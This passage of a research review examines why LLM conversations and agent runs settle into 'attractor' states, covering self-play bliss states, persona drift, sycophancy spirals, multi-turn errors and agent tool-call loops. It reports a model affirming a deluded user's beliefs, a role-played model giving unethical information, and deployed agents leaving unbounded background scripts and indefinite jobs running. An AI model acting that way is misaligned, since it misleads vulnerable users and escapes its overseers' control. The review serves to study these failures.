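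Training could make a model more inclined to raise a subject or more inclined to match what its partner has just written. Preference training could plausibly increase matching, because raters may reward agreement and warmth, but SFT can increase it too. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025) compared small Pythia base models with versions fine-tuned on dialogue. In the smallest model, word overlap, which the study treats as a sign of mirroring, rose from 0.010 to 0.142, close to the 0.153 in the example replies. The variety of the replies also more than doubled, so a model can become both more varied and more imitative of its partner in the same round of training.

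The amplification model also predicts how a settled conversation should respond to a disturbance. If *b* is below 1, the gap between the disturbed level and the settled one is multiplied by *b* each turn. The gap halves in one turn at *b* = 0.5 and in about seven turns at *b* = 0.9. The conversations that magnify a bias most should therefore also be the slowest to return to their settled level.

Ko and Geiping's debates show some of the divergence we would expect if conversation amplifies small early differences between models. Of the six models scored for emotional neutrality, Nemotron and Grok 4.1 were the most neutral in the early turns and became more neutral, with Nemotron rising from 0.71 to 0.86 and Grok from 0.66 to 0.79. The other four started lower and fell further, with Gemini going from 0.41 to 0.23. But Qwen started at 0.61, not far below Grok, and fell to 0.41, so a small early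 difference can't be the whole cause.

One trait and two fixed numbers are too few to describe a whole conversation. Claude Opus 4's talk of consciousness gave way to gratitude and then near-silence, and modelling that shift would take at least three interacting traits. Verbatim loops would require *b* to grow with every repetition. More importantly for the training claim, the feedback works the same way whether the bias comes from web text, SFT or a reward model.

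### Base and chat models in the same chain

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* fitted nearly the same equation to data and compared base models with their chat versions. In its chains, a model rewrote a text 50 times, seeing only the latest version each time. The researchers scored the text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, then fitted a straight line that predicted the final score from the initial one:

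final score = *I* + *s* × initial score.

They call the line's fixed point, *I*/(1 − *s*), the attractor's position. The attractor is strongest when *s* is near 0, where the starting text has almost no effect.

They ran these chains with the base and Instruct versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3 70B. The base models also had attractors by this definition. Post-training moved the length attractor down and the difficulty attractor up, and hardly moved those for toxicity and positivity. It made the toxicity attractor stronger and the difficulty attractor weaker. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning strengthens an attractor when people largely agree about what they want, and weakens it when their preferences differ.

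This is the best controlled evidence that post-training reshapes tendencies that the base model already has. But its definition of a strong attractor is loose, because a chain that ended in random text would also have a slope near 0 and qualify. Rewriting a text is also very different from conversation. Finally, the comparison treats post-training as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

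The same study gives evidence that first replies don't reliably predict later ones. On one task, Mistral-7B's first rewrites were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine rewrites Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's.

### Is the model going back to its base?

The MATS author theorizes that long self-play is so unlike post-training data that the model gradually loses its assistant habits and base-model behaviour re-emerges. If so, the base model should reach similar endings in a similar format, and loops should fade as SFT strengthens the model's habits.

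The Olmo files give little support to the second prediction. In the 7-billion-parameter Think line, the compression ratio was 21.7 after 1,000 steps of SFT, 39.4 after 10,000 and 46.3 after 43,000. There is only one file per checkpoint and the rise is uneven, but SFT seems to have made these conversations more repetitive. The loops were also full of offers to help and reminders that the speaker is an AI, which are typical of SFT data even if the tendency to repeat them predates SFT.

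Models' descriptions of the world offer more support. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a survey to Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. The base model rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do, and the chat version rated it lower on all three. In the other models they tested, a long dialogue between two copies raised the scores back towards the human range. This fits a partial return to the base model, but a conversation full of wonder and cosmic unity might raise those scores in any model.

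*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) adds a possible mechanism. When the researchers removed the effect of safety fine-tuning from finished chat models, the models attributed more mind to themselves and to other things, and expressed more belief in God and the supernatural. Safety training had apparently suppressed these tendencies. If long self-play weakens that suppression, talk of consciousness could return without having been taught at any stage of training. The study doesn't cover self-play, so this last step is a guess.

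### An unfinished character with nothing to do

The blogger nostalgebraist, whom Astral Codex Ten credits with a good partial explanation, emphasises how little of the assistant character developers define. They specify that it is helpful, honest and harmless but leave most of the rest blank, so the model has to invent an inner life when a conversation calls for one. On this view, the way long conversations end should change when developers define the character differently, even if the base model and training method stay the same. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises how Claude's favourite subject changed between generations. That change is consistent with this view, but Anthropic changed much else between those models.

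A related explanation is that two assistants have no user to give them a task. Each offers help, thanks the other for its offer, and waits. The SFT loops in Olmo look like this. The missing task would also explain why a practical opening matters so much, as when an arithmetic problem kept DeepSeek V4 Flash from drifting into bliss.

The rewriting chains are a cleaner test of how much freedom matters. Attraction was strongest when the model was told to continue the text, weaker when it was told to take inspiration from it, and weakest when it was told to rephrase it. The researchers then varied only the size of the change they asked for, from "very minor" to "radical", and more freedom again meant stronger attraction for every property except length. When GPT-3.5 started with an angry message to a former friend, 50 rounds of rephrasing still left a letter ending a friendship, while 50 rounds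 of continuing produced a eulogy about kindness and light.

Lack of a task can't fully explain these attractors, though. Opus 4 sometimes entered the bliss state in the middle of an assigned task, and asking one copy to play a user did not restore ordinary conversation. Base models also loop, even though they haven't been trained to act as assistants.

### Does the model want to be there?

The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* considers whether the bliss state satisfies a preference of the model. With no user to help, the model might turn to whatever else it likes. A commenter considered this explanation nearly proven because Claude had described the transcripts as joyous and worth continuing.

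The post's author replied that Claude probably has little insight into why its conversations go where they do, and would likely describe many other pleasant scenes in the same way. Claude could also call a state joyous without steering towards it. When Claude chooses among tasks, it tends to favour useful ones, such as designing a cheap water filter for disaster areas. Anyone who attributes the attractor to Claude's preferences has to explain why two copies left to talk freely don't spend thirty turns on a task like that.

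Anthropic's exit experiment is even harder to reconcile with the theory that models head for bliss because they want it. Copies of Opus 4 that could leave did so before the spiritual stage, when they should have stayed if they wanted bliss. They may still have enjoyed the philosophy and gratitude that came first. GPT-5.2's steady return to procedures looks more like a preference, in the weak sense of a consistent choice.

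A more likely explanation, according to the post, is that conversation itself drives the change. Each reply might be a little simpler, more certain, more self-referential or harder to contradict than the last, and "everything is one" is near the limit on all four. This alone would lead every model to a similar ending, but GPT-5.2 and Grok end up elsewhere, so the outcome must also depend on some difference between models. The post's least favoured explanation is a breakdown, for example because identical copies lose track of which is which. Pairing different models should prevent that confusion, but Claude and Grok still finished in near-wordless symbols.

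These explanations are largely compatible. I don't think the evidence is strong enough to choose one, but feedback combined with the lack of a task explains the most observations with the fewest assumptions.

### An experiment that would decide

The deciding experiment would train several versions of one base model: one with SFT only, one with SFT and DPO, one with SFT and RLHF, and one with only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A fifth version should get extra SFT in place of DPO, because otherwise any apparent effect of DPO could come from the additional training. A sixth should get DPO on pairs with randomly assigned winners, to show whether the preference judgments matter or only the training method.

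The Allen Institute for AI's *OLMo* repository describes models trained in two stages, first mostly on web pages and then on a smaller, higher-quality dataset, with a checkpoint published at least every 1,000 steps. Researchers could therefore test a base model from before the second stage as a baseline, when it has probably seen fewer examples of assistant-like text.

Every version would talk to itself in the same plain transcript format, with a few sample turns to prompt the base model to continue the conversation. The chat versions would also run in their usual format, to measure the effect of the format alone. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had much of this setup. They gave their survey questions to the Llama base model as a plain transcript, but they didn't run it in a dialogue. They also found that about 30% of the base model's nominally safe answers to harmful requests were incoherent,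 a problem any such study will have to handle. Researchers should count incoherent conversations separately, because otherwise a base model that rambles will look like one that has escaped the attractor.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in looping from 70% to 40%, a study needs about 42 conversations per version. For a fall from 50% to 40%, it needs nearly 400 per version. Even the larger number is realistic, because short replies from a 7-billion-parameter model take little compute.

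Training a second base model with the same recipes would help show whether the endings come from the base model or from post-training. If each recipe leads to the same ending on both base models, post-training determines the ending. If each base model reaches its own ending whatever the recipe, post-training at most makes that ending easier or harder to reach. If a model never settles after SFT alone but does after DPO, and DPO with randomly chosen winners doesn't have this effect, preference training would have created the attractor in that model.

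To study how training acts, researchers could also give each of these versions an identical conversation with either a calm or a rapturous last message and compare the replies. The level of the reply to the calm message gives an estimate of *a*, and the difference between the two replies gives *b*. A model whose *b* rises at DPO while *a* stays the same would look unchanged in every test of its first replies but still reach a different level by turn 30.

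## Do conversations between a person and a model settle in the same way?

Conversations between a person and a model usually don't seem to settle in the same way. People tend to bring a task, change the subject and leave when the task is done, which keeps the conversation from ending the way it does between two models. A conversation probably can settle if the person keeps pressing one theme and takes up whatever the model adds to it. The evidence is mostly indirect, because nearly all the long experiments use a second model as the user.

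### What a person changes

The simple feedback model assumes that both speakers behave alike. With a person, each side needs its own equation:

model's level = *a* + *b* × user's last level

user's level = *c* + *d* × model's last level

*a* and *b* mean the same as before, *c* is how much of the trait the person brings unprompted, and *d* is how much the person takes up from the model's replies. If the conversation settles, the model's level is (*a* + *bc*)/(1 − *bd*). The table uses made-up numbers and keeps the model the same (*a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.9) while varying its partner.

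| Partner | *c* | *d* | Model settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| A user with a task | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| A user who presses the subject and ignores the replies | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A user who presses the subject and takes up the replies | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.86 |

The model reaches the same level, 0.50, with a second copy of itself as with a user who ignores its replies, but for different reasons. After one calm message, the two copies climb back to 0.50 by themselves. If the user drops the subject, the model falls to 0.05 and stays there, because only the user's messages were keeping it higher. A conversation that stays strange for an hour is therefore evidence of an attractor only if the model stays strange after the person changes the subject.

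### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced a way to measure how far a model's character moves during a conversation. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and also as themselves. They averaged the hidden states for each role, then subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the model answering as itself. This gave a direction in the space of hidden states. At one end, the model behaves like its usual helpful self, and at the other like a hermit, a pilgrim or a ghost.

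They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 as the user. The models stayed near the default in coding and writing, but all three drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI, whichever model played the user. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on itself had the strongest effect.

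The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect) but hardly predicted the change since the previous reply (0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. If so, the user's input is what keeps the model at its position, and the drift fails the test of independence. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, though, because much of the prediction may come from differences in subject between conversations, such as code and grief. Messages within a conversation also resemble each other, which leaves little change for the latest one to predict. Sending the same message after different conversation histories would be a better test.

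One conversation came closer to showing a return to the model's default state. The first message told Qwen to play a broker who arranges insider trading, which moved its hidden states far from the default. Requests for ordinary explanations gradually brought them back. Qwen had consistently given unethical information earlier, but it now refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. Lu and colleagues call this an "Assistant attractor". But the hidden states moved away again when the user asked about the broker's background, so they still depended on what the user was asking.

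To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis. At certain layers of the network, software applies the rule

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

where *h* is the hidden state, *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along it and τ is the minimum. A state above the minimum stays as it is, and a state below it moves up to the minimum. This "activation capping" cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. That figure comes from prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, however, and not from long conversations.

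The evidence for long conversations consists of only a few replayed cases. In one, a user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, Qwen hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. The replay kept the user's messages unchanged, so it can't show how a person would have responded to the calmer replies.

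The axis may also help explain why models slide into the spiritual language of the bliss state. When the researchers pushed Llama and Gemma far from the default, both models began to write mystical, poetic prose. Pushing two base models in the opposite direction produced more therapists and consultants and fewer mentions of a spiritual or religious purpose. The contrast between assistant and mystic seems to exist before post-training, which moves the model to the assistant end but "only loosely tethers" it there. However, the experiments did not include a model talking to its own copy.

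### Assigned characters fade

Developers often give a model another character or a standing instruction, but the effect tends to fade. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different instructions, such as to reply in French or to be joyful, and had them talk to each other. In each of eight rounds, they replaced one message with a test question, and a program scored whether the reply still followed the instruction. Averaged over 200 pairings, the tested copy followed its own instruction less and less and began to follow its partner's. In a smaller model, attention to the instruction dropped with each new turn, which may be part of the cause. Both speakers were models, so the experiment resembles self-play more than ordinary use.

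Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested conversations closer to ordinary use. They assigned eight fictional characters to seven newer models and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Half of the dialogues used real people's requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe, and the other half asked about the character. The characters faded in both, but more with the practical requests. The models' personality scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no character assigned. Their refusals of unsafe requests also moved closer to that default.

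This experiment meets the test of convergence better than most self-play experiments, because eight different characters moved towards one endpoint that had been identified in a separate run. The default assistant could be an attractor, with each assigned character as a disturbance. Alternatively, the model may gradually stop following the instruction to play a character, and so behave as if it had never received one, even if nothing pulls it towards the default. The requests were also fixed in advance, so the "user" never reacted to the model.

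Personas still fade in current models. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages, and four judge models rated the student's symptoms after every four messages. Repeating the full character description reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Instructions to correct the specific behaviours that had drifted reduced it by 87%, but no method eliminated it.

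These results are a problem for any long experiment with a simulated user, because the model playing the user also has an assigned character. If that character fades, the conversation becomes more like self-play, and the experiment will overstate how much a real conversation would drift.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at an equilibrium rather than accumulating indefinitely, and that reminders can lower this equilibrium. They measured drift by the KL divergence, *D*, between the tested model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. In their controlled task, a model kept rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points for eight turns while the user asked for changes such as a more conversational tone or a personal anecdote.

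In their model, the next *D* is the present *D* plus a systematic change that depends on *D*, plus noise, minus the effect of any reminder. The equilibrium is the level at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, they fitted a straight line,

change in *D* = intercept + slope × *D*,

which crosses zero at −intercept/slope. They interpret a negative slope as a restoring force.

A negative slope is not enough to show an equilibrium. Suppose *D* varies at random around 15 and each turn is independent of the last. *D* then falls by 3 on average after a turn at 18 and rises by 3 on average after a turn at 12. The slope is −1 and the "equilibrium" is 15, although no deviation carries over to the next turn. A gradual return would give a slope between −1 and 0, such as −0.2 if a fifth of the gap closed each turn. The table shows the fitted values.

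| Model | Reminders | Slope | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Four of the six slopes are within 0.25 of −1, the value expected from independent noise. With such noise, the line should also explain about half of the variation in the changes, and it explains 49% for both GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B without reminders. A slope of −2.44 would mean that a conversation 1 unit above equilibrium was 1.4 below it a turn later and 2.1 above it the turn after that. These swings would keep growing, which breaks the condition for settling in the researchers' model. An eight-turn run gives only seven changes to fit, so a slope this extreme is probably noise.

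The data count against steady accumulation, at least over eight turns. But they look the same as data from a process with no memory, so they don't show that a disturbed conversation returns to an equilibrium.

The evidence that reminders help is better. In simulated shop and airline conversations, two reminders of the goal lowered the average divergence by 6–12% and raised a judge's ratings from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. But the estimated equilibrium for Llama 70B in the rewriting task rose slightly with reminders. The tested models played the customer in the shop and airline conversations, so those results also concern simulated users.

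### Early mistakes that last

A conversation can also go wrong because the model guesses too soon. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later turns how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. Putting all the pieces in a single message lowered performance by only about 5%. The models often filled in missing details, proposed a full solution early and then relied on it too much.

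Newer models have the same problem. Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of test in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and found losses from 14 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B.

An attractor should bring runs of the same task together. Wrong guesses that last to the end of a conversation fail this test, even though the conversation seems unable to leave them, because the runs spread apart. When Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times, revealing the instruction piece by piece lowered the score of a good run (the 90th percentile) by 16%, but it more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs, to about 50 points. Even at temperature 0, the gap was about 30 points in the two models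 tested.

The mistakes also seem to last because the earlier replies are still in the context. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59 when the user revealed the pieces gradually and 77 when a final message repeated them all. It scored 91 when given the same pieces in a fresh conversation, so keeping the earlier exchange in the context lowered its score by 14 points. Withdrawing a request may not undo its effect either, since *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that leading models sometimes treat withdrawn content as still in force. This resembles a return to an earlier state after a disturbance, but the withdrawn text is still in the context for the model to use.

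Li, Li and colleagues tested the role of the model's earlier replies by replaying finished conversations with the same user messages but with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of failures became successes and 15% of successes became failures. The average score across all tasks rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that earlier replies can help as well as harm. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) suggests that good replies help partly by restating requirements that the model might otherwise lose.

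The researchers replaced one reply at a time in 157 conversations where the model had failed a task it could solve from a complete instruction. In 48% of these conversations, at least one replacement led to success. This figure probably exaggerates the effect, because they tried about six replacements per conversation. If rerunning a conversation without any edit turned failure into success 10% of the time, six attempts would succeed at least once in 47% of cases. To account for this, the researchers compared edited and unedited reruns with Qwen3-14B. Replacing one reply raised the average score by 0.085, a real but much smaller effect.

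These mistakes are therefore better described as dependent on history than as attractors. The first guess is partly chance, and it then stays in the text. If the mistake were an attractor, a model given a cleaned-up history should tend to make the same one again. About half of the failures remained after the cleanup, but the scores don't show whether the model made the same mistake.

More training can remove most of the loss in performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer in conversation as they would answer a complete instruction, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. Getting lost in conversation is therefore avoidable. It is unknown whether preference training encourages it, because Laban and colleagues tested only assistants that had already been trained.

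### Sycophancy and shared delusion

An agreeable model and a persistent user can reinforce each other in a way that looks more like self-play. *FIGS* (2026) measured when sycophancy appears in conversations with five user messages. Of the failures its judge cited, 6% were in the first reply, followed by 17%, 20%, 26% and 31% in the next four. The user's pressure and flattery also built up over the five turns, so the rise may reflect stronger input more than a change in the model. The share was still rising at the last turn, so there is no sign of a settled state.

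In tests on medical questions, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that models gave in to users who offered no evidence in 2.0% of single-turn trials and 8.7% of multi-turn trials. When users cited several fake sources, the rate rose to 3.1% in single-turn trials but fell to 5.7% in multi-turn trials. Repeated pressure evidently matters, but adding fake sources doesn't always make a model more likely to give in.

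The replayed conversation about AI sentience shows how such pressure could become a spiral. The user rejected Qwen's cautious answers, and Qwen became more affirming, which gave the user more to build on. In the equations above, both *b* and *d* were high. But this is a single case with a simulated user. It would show an attractor only if the user moved on to something unrelated and the model brought the delusion back.

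### How much carries over from two models to people?

A model's tendencies probably carry over to conversations with people better than its endings do. A model that matches its partner's tone will do so with a person too, and a phrase that has appeared ten times becomes more likely whoever wrote it. But the ending also depends on the partner. Ko and Geiping suggest that without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. When the partner keeps making practical requests, the best evidence suggests that the conversation settles into ordinary assistant behaviour rather than bliss or endless farewells.

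Most conversations with people also end too soon to settle. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran dialogues of over 100 rounds, which were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a public collection of chats. People can stop replying, and having that option also kept copies of Claude Opus 4 from reaching the spiritual stage.

Self-play should be most informative about conversations in which the person contributes little new material, such as long role-play, companionship, or a chat in which the user mostly types "go on". Real chat logs would be a better way to study these than asking a model to play the user, which did not restore ordinary conversation in the MATS experiments. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs to study delusion. A similar study of attractors could select long chats in which the person's messages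 grew shorter or began to repeat the model's phrases, and check whether those chats moved towards the endings the same model reaches in self-play. It could also check whether chats returned to their earlier pattern after the person suddenly changed the subject.

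## What do attractors mean for agents that run for hours or days?

Agents that work alone for hours can get stuck repeating the same steps. Small open models do this often, and most do it more once software shortens their history, but training can remove most of these loops. The strongest agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so loops don't stop long runs from succeeding. Nearly all the evidence is about how often agents repeat themselves, and hardly any is about whether an agent that leaves a loop goes back to it, so it is unclear how many of these loops are attractors.

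### How an agent run differs from a chat

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a command line. The model writes a tool call. A program called the harness runs the call and adds the result to the context, and then the model writes the next call.

Tool results can contain information that the model could not have written, such as an error message or a delivery date. An agent therefore has more chances to leave a loop than two copies of a model that see only each other's text. But repeating a call that changes nothing returns the same result, which gives the model no new reason to act differently. An agent can also usually submit its answer and stop, whereas two copies in self-play have to keep replying.

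Long runs outgrow the context window, so many harnesses use context compression, which replaces the older history with a summary, often written by the same model. If the summary leaves out that the agent has already searched a folder, the context may be identical to one in which the search never happened. At temperature 0, the model would make the same tool call in both cases. Unlike a growing transcript, a compressed one can therefore return to an earlier state.

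### Repeated calls after compression

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents loop. They count a step as looping if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result. In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and got the one at row 3, column 0. It later ran the same search twice more and got the same result, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. Eventually it marked the server and moved on.

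Most of the experiments used 300 tasks from CodeGym, which converts coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. The agent had up to 30 turns per task. Under compression, the harness summarised the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens, keeping the instructions, the task and the six latest messages. The table shows the share of runs with at least one looping step.

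| Model | Full history | Compressed history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The Gemini rows cover only the tasks that ran long enough to trigger compression, which happened at 1,400 tokens for these models. This restriction matters because longer runs loop more even without compression. In the paper's main comparison, which includes short full-history runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped 2.9 times as often under compression. When the comparison is limited to the same tasks, the ratio is 1.9. Llama looped just as often with its full history as it did under compression.

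The researchers also tested whether losing the record of a call causes repeats. They made two versions of each of 300 compressed histories from Qwen3-8B's runs, one with the record of the latest completed call and one without it. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and in 48.8% without it. The two versions differed only in that record, so removing it must have caused the extra repeats.

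The same test suggests that these loops start differently from verbatim loops in ordinary text. In ordinary text, a sentence's appearance makes the model more likely to repeat it, but in this test the record of a completed call made the model far less likely to repeat the call.

The record of earlier calls does less to prevent repeats as the run goes on. A follow-up test used 150 points at which Qwen3-8B had looped. The model repeated the call in 4.9% of samples when the context ended right after the call first ran, and in 16.5% when the context included everything up to the loop. Even under compression, 25% of runs repeated a call that was still in the context verbatim. Compression therefore adds to a problem that Qwen3-8B has without it.

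### Looping runs fail more often

In compressed runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the tasks on which it looped and 12% of the tasks on which it didn't. Qwen3-8B failed 85% and 68%, and the averages over six models were 59.5% and 33.4%.

These are correlations. A hard task can make an agent both loop and fail, and it usually takes more steps, which gives the agent more chances to repeat a call. The looping group also ranges from runs with a single repeated call to runs that never recovered. A better test would remove the loops while keeping the tasks the same.

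### Training a model on its own loops

DeLoop is also the name of the training method that Chen and colleagues propose. When an agent loops and later recovers, the method pairs the looping call with the first later step that is a different call and not itself a repeat. DPO then trains the model to prefer that later step in the context where it had looped. In the server example, the model learns to prefer marking the server to searching again. The loss for each pair is

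−log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))),

where y⁺ is the recovery step, y⁻ is the looping call, π is the model in training and π_ref is the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the recovery becomes more likely relative to the looping call than it was in the original model.

A program finds the pairs by comparing calls and results, so nobody has to judge whether the run went well. For Qwen3-8B, 83% of the 8,000 pairs came from runs that failed. Every pair comes from a loop that the agent left without help, so many of these loops are at most metastable.

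The table compares each model under compression before and after this training.

| Model | Looping runs | Task success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

These results give a rough check on whether loops cause failure. Qwen3-8B failed 17 percentage points more often when it looped, and training removed loops from 51% of its runs. If the loops had caused the whole gap, success should have risen by about 0.51 × 17, or 9 points, but it rose by 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts a rise of 7.1 points, and success rose by 7.2. This match looks like good evidence that loops cause failure in the larger model, but removing them was evidently not enough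 by itself to improve results. Training Qwen3-14B on the smaller model's pairs cut its loop rate even further, to 9.3%, yet its success rate slipped to 44.3%.

The 8B model partly learned to finish sooner. At 250 points where the original model had looped, the trained model repeated the looping call less often (6.0% vs. 15.6%) and submitted a final answer much more often (24.0% vs. 3.6%). It took the recorded recovery step about as often as before. On 164 of the 300 tasks, it answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of its runs on these tasks, the same share as the original model, in 2.7 steps instead of 13.0.

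An agent can also avoid loops by stopping early. With a higher learning rate, Qwen3-8B looped in only 0.7% of runs, but it took 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks. Chen and colleagues prove a limit that explains this trade-off. If every action after compression has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, an agent that averages no more than ε repeats per task can take at most ε/δ such actions on average. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is five actions. To take more actions without more repeats, the agent has to lower δ by getting better at recognising what it has already done.

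### Preference training that removes loops

In this study, preference training removed a loop, which counts against the idea that such training itself creates loops. The preferences came from a rule about repeated calls, not from human raters, so the result doesn't show what training on human preferences would do.

The effect of DPO depends on which action the preference pairs favour. On a separate set of 128 tasks, the untrained model looped in 66.1% of runs. It looped in 69.5% after DPO on pairs of actions picked at random from its own runs, but in only 9.4% after a similar amount of training on real loop pairs.

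Training on the looping call matters as much as training on the recovery. After SFT on the recovery steps alone, 37.7% of runs looped, compared with 6.1% after DPO on the full pairs. DPO worked mainly by making the looping call less likely. In the training logs, that call's average log-probability fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while the recovery's fell only from −44.0 to −51.1. In another test, SFT on successful runs after DPO raised the looping rate from 6.5% to 29.7%, and a second round of DPO cut it to 2.3%.

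This supports the explanation suggested for the Olmo conversations, where verbatim loops also decreased after DPO. However, the Olmo preference data may not have contained many loops.

The effect carries over unevenly to other tasks. A version of Qwen3-8B trained with extra pairs from other environments looped on 1.2% of web-research questions, down from 22.4%, with the same accuracy. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the looping rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but in the science simulation ScienceWorld it fell only from 96.5% to 83.5%. Success rates, already below 10% in both simulations, fell slightly.

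### Loops among deployed agents

Agents that can message each other can also get into a conversational loop. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on their own virtual machines for two weeks, with email, chat, memory files and a command line. One researcher tried four times to trap two of them, Ash and Flux, in a loop. Both agents ran on the open model Kimi K2.5.

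In the first attempt, Ash had to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. It stopped after about three minutes. In the second, Ash had to update a file and watch it for changes. It started two background scripts with no stopping condition, announced that the setup was complete, and left them running. In the third, Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code so the two could compare. It resolved the confusion within about six minutes and ended the conversation.

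The fourth attempt did produce a long loop. The researcher told each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In that time the two agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

This is weak evidence for an attractor. The agents had been told to keep talking, and their first question was about coordination, so the prompt explains why they continued and much of what they discussed. They also used few tokens, under 7,000 a day. The background scripts are more worrying in practice. They would have kept running even if the model had stopped producing text, so measuring repetition in its text would not detect them.

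### Loops that the software allows

A model may keep requesting the same action, but the loop continues only if the program running the model keeps carrying out those requests. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles that could call a model or tool repeatedly with no effective limit. Their tool flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the projects searched. The most common kinds were unlimited retries (17 cases), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

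In one project, the program prompts a model for a plan and prompts it again whenever it can't parse the reply. In another, the program handles an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output." to the history and calling the model again. Neither program limits the number of attempts. Agent frameworks offer such limits, but developers may leave them out or put them in the wrong place. For example, capping an inner agent's turns doesn't stop an outer loop from starting that agent again.

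Hou and colleagues analyzed the agents' code without running it, so their count includes loops that could run forever but may never have done so. The true number is probably higher, because their tool finds only faults visible in the code and nobody reviewed the projects it didn't flag.

A long loop often requires both a software fault and a model fault. A missing limit on attempts never matters if the model always returns a readable plan, and an unreadable reply does little harm if the harness stops after five attempts. A researcher can tell the two faults apart by changing one at a time. If a different model in the same harness gets out of the loop, the original model contributed to it. If the original model stops once the harness has a limit, the missing limit let the loop continue, although the model may still have been stuck when it stopped.

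### Wrong information can break a loop

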